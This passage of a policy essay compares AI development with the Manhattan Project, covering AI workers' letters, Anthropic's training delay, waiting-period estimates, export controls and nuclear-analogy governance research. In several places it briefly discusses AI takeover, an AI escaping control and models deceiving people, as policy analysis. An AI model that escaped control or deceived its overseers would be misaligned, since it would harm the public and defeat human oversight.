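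Some people have simpler reasons for working on AI. In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, Nielsen (2023) told an audience that included many AI workers about a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50 per cent. When Nielsen asked why they worked there, the person replied that "in the meantime I get to have a nice house and car". This was one conversation at a party, but Nielsen says it was a stark version of several others. He also warns against explaining the physicists' choices by later outcomes, such as the lives that an early end to the war may have saved, because most of them hardly thought about such things when they joined. Today's AI developers may likewise have started for one reason and now give another.

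Tallarita sees himself in Frederick Soddy, a pioneer of radioactivity who told an audience in 1904 that whoever controlled the energy in atoms could destroy the earth, but did not think it likely to happen. Tallarita has worried about superintelligence since 2015 and says the worry has not meaningfully affected his life choices.

### Letters and resignations

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter proposed that the laboratories use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit, and that governments impose the pause if the laboratories would not stop. Over 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier in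 March. No major developer promised to pause.

The pause in genetic engineering that led to Asilomar worked partly because the biologists who asked for it were giving up their own experiments. Few of the people who signed the 2023 call for a pause had a training run to give up. Altman said that April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He did not promise to pause, though doing so might have changed OpenAI's plans little.

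Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies tried something narrower in June 2024. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of the thirteen stayed anonymous. In a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", they asked companies to:

- stop using contracts that forbid criticism;
- let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent body;
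- support a culture of open criticism;
- not punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

This letter had better results, perhaps because it asked for less. OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from their promises of silence in May, after Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, left without making such a promise and journalists published the terms. In September 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers inside the company or to the authorities. It doesn't give them a general right to tell the press, which was the thirteen signatories' most controversial request. Franck and Szilard would have welcomed such protections, but a whistleblower law would not have helped them persuade the officials who read their warnings and disagreed.

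The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Within days, tens of thousands of people had signed, including Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The 2023 letter's six-month limit made the pause easier to accept, but it would have let everybody start again whether or not they had learned anything. The 2025 statement replaced the time limit with two conditions, and a developer in a hurry could reasonably fear that they would never be met. Congress did not pass a ban, and the companies continued their work.

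### Refusing the army

Early in 2026, some AI workers objected to a particular customer rather than to the whole technology. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human control. When the company would not drop these limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies in late February to stop using its products. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter asking their own companies to insist on the same limits.

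OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware team, resigned in protest in March. After widespread criticism, Altman said the company had rushed, and OpenAI added wording to the contract against domestic surveillance. The protests changed some terms, but they could not stop the Pentagon from finding another supplier within a day.

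Google's employees had more success in 2018, when several thousand protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage, and the company did not renew it. Other firms took over the work. In February 2025 Google also dropped its promise, made after those protests, not to build AI for weapons. Workers can evidently keep their employer out of a project for a while. Refusing may satisfy their consciences, as it satisfied Lise Meitner's, but the project stops only if every capable company refuses.

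### Six weeks or three days

The most substantial attempt by a leading developer to hold back came in November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Anthropic planned to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

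Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that besides the delay, Anthropic was moving over 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to alignment, security and monitoring. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making future models more capable.

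Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The next day, Lifland (2026) responded in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* with an estimate from the AI Futures Project, his AI forecasting group, which Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. According to the group's model, the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

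Amodei is counting how late one training run starts, while Lifland is estimating how much later AI becomes dangerous. That depends on all the research in between, and Anthropic's researchers kept working. Amodei says in a footnote that smaller experiments will let the company recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can be right. Suppose that during a six-week delay the researchers improve their methods enough to cut two weeks from the training run. The new model then arrives four weeks late instead of six, and in those four weeks they use the previous model to help with their research. If the new one would have made them 10 per cent faster, they lose about 10 per cent of 28 days' progress, or roughly three days.

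The delay may still be worthwhile for the reason Amodei gave. Six weeks of preparation could matter more than three days of lost progress suggests if they prevent the theft of the model's weights, or if the company finds a flaw in its alignment methods before training instead of afterwards. But the delay should not count as six extra weeks for the world to prepare.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a more basic concern, that Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computing power for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public promise, someone inside the company would expose a sham. That is plausible, and much more so than before the "right to warn" letter, but being able to check would be much better.

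### What a joint delay might do

The 14-day wait is shorter than the six-week delay but probably does more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Häggström (2026) was still appalled by it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. He now thought that slowing to 85 was a closer comparison. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level, in which case the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

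Even that is too generous if research continues during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because researchers can go on using the best model already in service, which is only slightly behind. The main estimates for different measures are these:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
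|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
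| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement does not independently confirm them. Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The ranking of the measures is still informative, because those with the largest effects are the ones that reduce the research itself.

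The last row is *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which proposes that companies move their chips to other uses. In its example, a company cuts the share of computing power it spends on making models more capable from 64 to 19 per cent, and raises the share it spends on serving customers from 19 to 51 per cent. The company would give up less than if it switched chips off, because serving customers brings in revenue. To let competitors trust one another, each company would log every job its chips do, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. This kind of check is meant to address the doubt that Joliot's team had about the 1939 secrecy pact.

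The weak point is separating capabilities research from safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that capabilities research is hard to define and has many borderline cases. A company under pressure would have a strong incentive to find safety benefits in whatever it wanted to do. Larsen and Dean also think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to arrange something more lasting.

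Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing as "infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want an authoritarian state to build powerful AI first, values what AI could do for medicine and science, and believes that people can build it safely. He and Lifland disagree mainly about that last point. American companies might fit most of a year or two of careful safety work into their lead over China, but Lifland thinks the work will take much longer, in which case no American delay can be long enough unless China slows down too.

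The companies have at least begun to discuss the question. Scientific American reports that Anthropic planned to bring governments, researchers and rivals together to determine whether a coordinated slowdown could work, and that sceptics see its warnings as a way of inviting regulation while it keeps racing. The warnings could be both sincere and self-interested, because a company that wants everybody to slow down also has a commercial reason to want rules that apply to its competitors.

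### Twenty days in June

The US government had meanwhile shown that it could act faster than any of these plans. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the laws on what technology may go abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could offer again on 1 July. Parekh writes that the government then restricted OpenAI's best models too. Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result in October as a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order on AI that month had disclaimed one. By August, Siegler (2026) thought in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies looked "sort of paused", like racing drivers behind a safety car, without any formal agreement among them.

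Three years of letters had not taken any model off the market, but a company withdrew one after a single government order. Withdrawing a model from sale does not stop anyone from developing the next one, however, and METR found that Anthropic's research was moving faster than ever that autumn. Lifland supports giving the government power to block training as well as sales. He expects "many huge problems" with this power, but prefers it to letting companies weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

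A government with that power will not always use it for caution. In 1950 Truman overruled the scientists who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In February 2026 the Trump administration cut off Anthropic for refusing to lift limits on how the military could use its models. Less than four months later, the administration ordered the company to take its best models off the market.

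## The dispute over whether AI resembles the bomb

Export controls, which the US government used on Anthropic's models, also serve to keep weapons technology from rival countries. Whether such tools suit AI depends partly on how much AI resembles a weapon. But people who compare AI with the atomic bomb often claim both that AI is like a nuclear weapon and that AI researchers are in the same position as the atomic scientists. Those scientists had helped make something dangerous, understood the danger before most people did, and had no power to decide how others would use it. One AI researcher had this position in mind when he wrote in Scientific American, "I am determined that we not repeat the nuclear weapons story."

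Either claim can be true without the other. The biologists who paused their experiments in 1974 were in much the same position as the atomic scientists, though plasmids don't resemble bombs. An engineer who maintains warheads today works on nuclear weapons but has no new danger to reveal, because the world has known about the bomb since 1945.

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina argue that the two technologies and the efforts to build them have little in common. They suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison for AI. The grid grew piecemeal, mostly in private hands at first, and changed many things gradually. But they accept one similarity, which is that technical experts are good at creating a technology and usually have little influence over its use, as the scientists who wrote the Franck Report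 discovered. That is still true of most AI researchers, though less so of the few executives who own or run AI companies.

### One technology with many uses

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that AI is not a weapon, though armies can put it into weapons, and that most of its uses will probably be commercial. By contrast, fission's most important political use is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.

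Harmful uses are harder to separate from good ones in AI than in nuclear technology. In the *Bulletin* article *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that a country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. The United States relies on this distinction in its nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. An AI model has no separate peaceful mode, so a system that helps chemists find a drug could also help a terrorist make a poison.

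France routinely extracts plutonium to make fuel for power stations, so Klyman and Piliero separate civilian from military nuclear technology too sharply when they say that extracting it has no peaceful purpose. The American consultants of 1946 wanted an international body to own the dangerous plants because governments could misuse them. Even so, inspectors can look for an enrichment plant, but nobody can tell by looking at a row of computers whether its users are designing medicines or poisons.

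Because AI has many uses, withholding research on it has greater drawbacks. A researcher who withholds a general method for improving AI may delay medical discoveries along with weapons, whereas no patient lost a treatment when Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos. The good uses also give researchers more reason to stay in the field and try to influence it. Warnings about AI have to be more specific. Franck's group could ask the government not to drop the bomb on Japan without notice, but an official would get almost no guidance from a request to be careful with AI.

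### Uranium, chips and copies

Klyman and Piliero find one fortunate similarity between AI and the bomb. Training an advanced model takes many specialised chips, just as making a bomb takes enriched uranium or plutonium. In 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two thirds of the world's computing power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

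AI Frontiers doubts that this will last. Smugglers have reportedly taken many advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make their own. Better algorithms also let developers do more with each chip. If, to use an invented rate, the number of chips needed for a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years, and a limit on chips that stops a small country now would no longer stop it. Bomb designers have also learned to use less plutonium, but physical limits prevent them from halving the amount indefinitely.

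AI and the bomb differ more as finished products than in their raw materials. Soviet spies sent home a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to build reactors, make plutonium and test a bomb. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it. If a company publishes the weights, anyone can get them. Klyman and Piliero add that many models only a generation behind the best are free to download, and that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little more.

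A developer can therefore restrict access to a model effectively before releasing its weights, but hardly at all afterwards. Leo Szilard had a little more room for error in 1939, because even a physicist who read all the fission research he wanted to keep secret would still have needed factories to build a bomb. Cooperation is also harder to arrange for AI. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments only two, so an agreement between a couple of governments would do little unless they could also make their companies comply.

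For these reasons, Klyman and Piliero would focus less on restricting access to AI and more on limiting how governments use it. They suggest that the United States and China promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. The two governments could also notify each other of dangerous incidents and the start of large training runs, as American and Soviet ships had to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Companies would have to assess a model's risks in a secure facility before releasing it.

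One proposed precedent for agreements on AI is a 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. It is not very encouraging, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Such promises are still worth having, since they don't require anyone to control every copy of a model. But they only restrain people, so they would do nothing about a system that nobody controls.

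### Knowing when it works

Martin and Halina write that by 1942 the bomb was a difficult engineering problem with a clear goal. Physicists knew that enough of the right material in a small enough space would explode, and after the test in New Mexico everyone on the project knew they had succeeded. AI researchers, by contrast, do not agree on what general intelligence is or how they would recognise it.

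Parts of this argument now look weak. In 2019 no AI project had anything like the Manhattan Project's budget, which Martin and Halina put at about $30 billion in modern money. Anthropic has since raised more than twice that in a single sale of shares. Martin and Halina also thought a crash programme would be a risky investment while the principles of intelligence remained unknown, but companies have built very capable systems without understanding them well. The physics of the bomb was also less settled than they suggest. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group at Los Alamos found that reactor-made plutonium released too many stray neutrons for the simplest bomb design, and the laboratory had to reorganise its work around a much harder one.

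The lack of a clear finishing line still matters, as the defence analyst Iskander Rehman explains in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Aircraft detected the Soviet nuclear test in 1949 by catching its dust in paper filters, and even then some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe the evidence. Rehman expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence. Governments may not know that a rival has built it, and its own makers may recognise it only gradually.

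AI also keeps changing after people have agreed on rules for it. An arms control expert quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* said that weapons programmes evolve but "it's not like the underlying capacity of the system itself evolves". A limit on AI might be out of date within months, whereas a treaty limit of 100 missile interceptors per side will mean much the same ten years later.

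All this makes it hard to say where a worried researcher should stop, but it also means that less is lost by stopping. AI Frontiers argues that having any nuclear weapon, even an old, crude one, transforms a country's position, whereas AI is more like engines or electricity, useful in proportion to how good it is. If so, a country or company in second place would lose some advantage by slowing down, but not everything. AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence could be an exception if it gave its first owner a lasting lead, which is what people who want to race expect.

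The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares AI with nuclear winter, the uncertain chain of disruptions that could follow a nuclear war, rather than with the explosions. Its examples are disinformation, polarising algorithms and fake media that weaken people's shared sense of reality. If this gradual damage is the main danger, researchers would do better to keep publishing measurements of it than to count down to midnight.

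### How far the experts agree

Physicists concluded within months of discovering fission that it could make a bomb, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about the dangers of AI. Yoshua Bengio said in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping because he feared an AI would design a lethal pathogen. Bengio and his frequent collaborator Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta, are both among the world's most cited scientists, but LeCun considers talk of existential risk ridiculous.

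The contrast is real, but the essay overstates how united the physicists were. Fermi and Bohr were both sceptical in early 1939. However, measurements could answer the physicists' question, and Fermi's reactor settled much of it. Tests of current AI models can show whether those models deceive people, but they cannot settle whether a much more capable one would try to take over.

After Hiroshima, the atomic scientists did not have to persuade anybody that the bomb worked, so they could focus on arguing about what to do. AI researchers have to convince people of the danger and of a remedy at the same time. Their warnings are harder to make but potentially more useful, because the public cannot see the danger for itself. Disagreement among researchers hinders restraint more than it hinders warnings, since a laboratory whose leaders share LeCun's doubts about the danger has no reason to join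 a pause.

But it does not show that AI researchers are in a different position from the atomic scientists. Most of the physicists Szilard asked for secrecy in 1939 were less worried than he was.

### Danger from the system itself

Rehman thinks alignment has no nuclear equivalent. A nuclear weapon harms people when somebody uses it or makes a mistake with it. During the Cold War people feared a doomsday device that might go off by accident, but even that would have been a simple machine with no will of its own. Nuclear security mostly means controlling people through locks, treaties and chains of command. AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit the people who made it.

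The closest parallel in the 1940s to the worry about losing control of AI was the fear that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. That danger would have come from the device itself, regardless of who set it off or why. The theorists could calculate that it would not happen, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation. If their worry about control is justified, their position is more like that of the theorists at Berkeley in 1942 than that of Franck's group in 1945.

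The Los Alamos scientists could build a bomb and leave Truman to decide whether to use it, but an AI that escapes control could do harm before any official had decided anything. This considerably strengthens the argument for holding back, because it would then be too late to tell the government not to misuse the AI. Anyone hoping to influence the system from inside the company would have to do so while the company was still developing it.

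Other researchers worry more about what people will do with AI, and the bomb is an imperfect guide to that too. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the American president, who can launch nuclear weapons on his own authority, with the heads of frontier AI companies, who make momentous decisions about releasing models. She thinks the analogy is useful because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's power to launch alone, members of Congress have tried to limit it, and some other nuclear countries involve more than one person in the decision.

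She also explains how AI differs from the bomb. Nuclear missiles could kill huge numbers of people in half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, when malicious people use it to make biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure. A president knows roughly what a warhead will do to its target, but a company releasing a model has to imagine what millions of strangers will do with it, so the decision needs a wider range of experts than the people who built the model.

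In Gibbons's comparison, the head of an AI company corresponds to the president rather than to Oppenheimer. Even if AI is as dangerous as the bomb, its most powerful makers would not be in the atomic scientists' position, because they would be giving the orders. One response would be to require someone else's consent before a release. Such a requirement is easier to write into a company's rules than to enforce, as OpenAI's directors learned when they tried to remove Sam Altman.

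### What researchers take from nuclear history

Despite these many differences, some researchers use the comparison to inform AI policy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, reviewed their work. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then followed up their references. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, theory or institutions. She excluded those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to cover particular military uses of AI. She sorted the remaining 43 into four problem areas.

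| Problem area | Nuclear precedent | Example of what researchers propose or conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a transformative technology | Discovery of fission and the first attempts at control | Start safety research early, because secrets leak and rivals stay close behind |
| International security and strategy | Arms races and deterrence | Rivals deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt |
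| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and arms control treaties | Monitor advanced chips instead of trying to monitor software |
| Safety regulation within countries | Rules and liability law for nuclear power | Make developers show that risks are below a set level |

Hatz replies to critics that most of these researchers are not looking for a nuclear policy to copy. She thinks the analogy helps them in three other ways. It gives them concepts, such as deterrence, for describing competition between states, and cautions about what may fail. It also widens people's imagination, because a proposal to put the world's computing power under an international monopoly sounds less outlandish once they know that the United States offered something similar for uranium in 1946.

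She is most convincing about imagination, which the comparison can aid even if AI and the bomb have little in common. Borrowed concepts can also produce unexpected results. One team whose work she describes combined a model of nuclear arms races with models of competition for patents and found that investing in safety could sometimes increase the danger by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner. But borrowed concepts can mislead too. Deterrence by sabotage works only if each country can tell when the other is close to superintelligence, and the Modern War Institute essay gives good reason to doubt that they can.

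Warnings drawn from nuclear history depend more on AI's resemblance to the bomb than Hatz allows. The failure of the Baruch plan is a warning for AI only if the causes of that failure, including Stalin, are present again. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI. The many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" fit this description, since they point out that software changes quickly and is hard to inspect. But the critics learned this by studying AI, and could have reached the same conclusion without knowing any nuclear history.

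The review also cannot show that the analogy has improved policy. Hatz left out works without recommendations, which excluded critics who simply advise against the comparison. Most of the 43 studies concern the technology and its control, and are much less informative about whether a worried researcher should speak out, stop work or stay on.

The 43 disagree about how well inspectors could verify an AI treaty. One researcher thinks they could do it about as well as they have verified nuclear treaties if they concentrated on chips. Others answer that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. Researchers also disagree about sharing safety technology. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a warhead. They would like to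 see an equivalent for AI. A study in Hatz's review found that sharing more complicated safety devices takes close cooperation and a great deal of trust, because each side may reveal secrets. An AI company might also reveal secrets by explaining how it controls its best model.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

Others use the same history to argue for going faster. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report's first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people in every kind of thinking. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which moves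 an order to the front of a supplier's queue. All twelve members approved the report.

Two commissioners defended the idea in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). Michael Kuiken said Americans should assume that "at any time we are going to be surprised" by China's progress, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to announce that China was ahead. Randall Schriver worried less about weak regulation than about complacency. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just startled Americans with a model that seemed to need much less computing power than American models.

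On 28 February 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, compared AI development to the Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge, where the project had enriched its uranium. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, adding that the United States had to win this race as it had won the first, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that scientists from nine national laboratories tried out AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic on research problems that day. Wright also promised to promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* quotes a later post in which he called the AI race "the second Manhattan project".

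The history supports this case better than its critics usually admit. The German army did start before Washington, and the Soviet test of 1949 surprised most American planners. A government that expects such surprises may reasonably start before it has proof. Kuiken also argues that he would rather see AGI in the hands of American democracy than the Chinese government. Many physicists felt something similar about Hitler, and even people who regret the bomb rarely wish that Germany had built it first.

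Still, the assumption that China may always be about to surprise America can never be proved wrong. The same kind of assumption would have kept the Manhattan Project running at full speed after Germany gave up, as happened. Chinese officials can assume the same about America. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission's report as calling the two countries "neck and neck", with each ahead in some technologies, which is less alarming than a lost race.

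The commissioners were weakest on the risk of losing control of AGI. When Axios asked Kuiken about it, he said he would rather the United States had the capability, and that people would have to confront the risks along the way. His answer addresses who should use AGI, but if the danger comes from the system itself, an American AGI that nobody can control is no safer for Americans than a Chinese one.

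Martin and Halina had made a more practical objection before the commission took its current position. The Manhattan Project succeeded because the science was ready, the goal was clear, the experts were in one place, money was nearly unlimited and everyone was afraid of Hitler. People who invoke the project rely on its prestige without checking whether those conditions apply. Money is now available, but the experts work for competing companies, and Congress would find it hard to write a contract for an AGI that nobody can define precisely enough to test.

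Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objects to the original Manhattan Project as well as to a new one for AI. It calls the original a warning about what happens when the state takes over science, secrecy silences dissent, and fear of a rival persists after the rival is gone. This describes 1944 and 1945 well but fits the project's beginning badly, because Germany had not yet abandoned its effort when Roosevelt approved the American one. The article also quotes an early study in which Frisch and Peierls predicted that radioactive material would kill many civilians and wrote that "this may make it unsuitable as a weapon". They saw the moral objection clearly but thought the German threat outweighed it.

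America also gained less from winning the race for the bomb than those who want to repeat it with AI hope to gain, because its monopoly lasted only four years. In an October 2026 nuclear policy podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda argued that with AI, as with nuclear weapons, it is more urgent to govern the technology at home before aiming for international frameworks. The atomic scientists' campaign gives this some support, since it had more effect on American law, through the McMahon Act, than on Soviet policy.

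A new Manhattan Project could also put AI researchers in a position much closer to that of the atomic scientists. Martin and Halina suspected that many people who call for one would be appalled if the government took experts from their jobs and put them in a remote laboratory under strict secrecy. The commission proposed a milder approach, contracts with companies, but companies that do secret work for the Pentagon also need staff with security clearances. The researchers who publicly resigned or signed letters in 2026 risked their careers and some of their money. If the government classified their work, they could go to prison for explaining what had frightened them.
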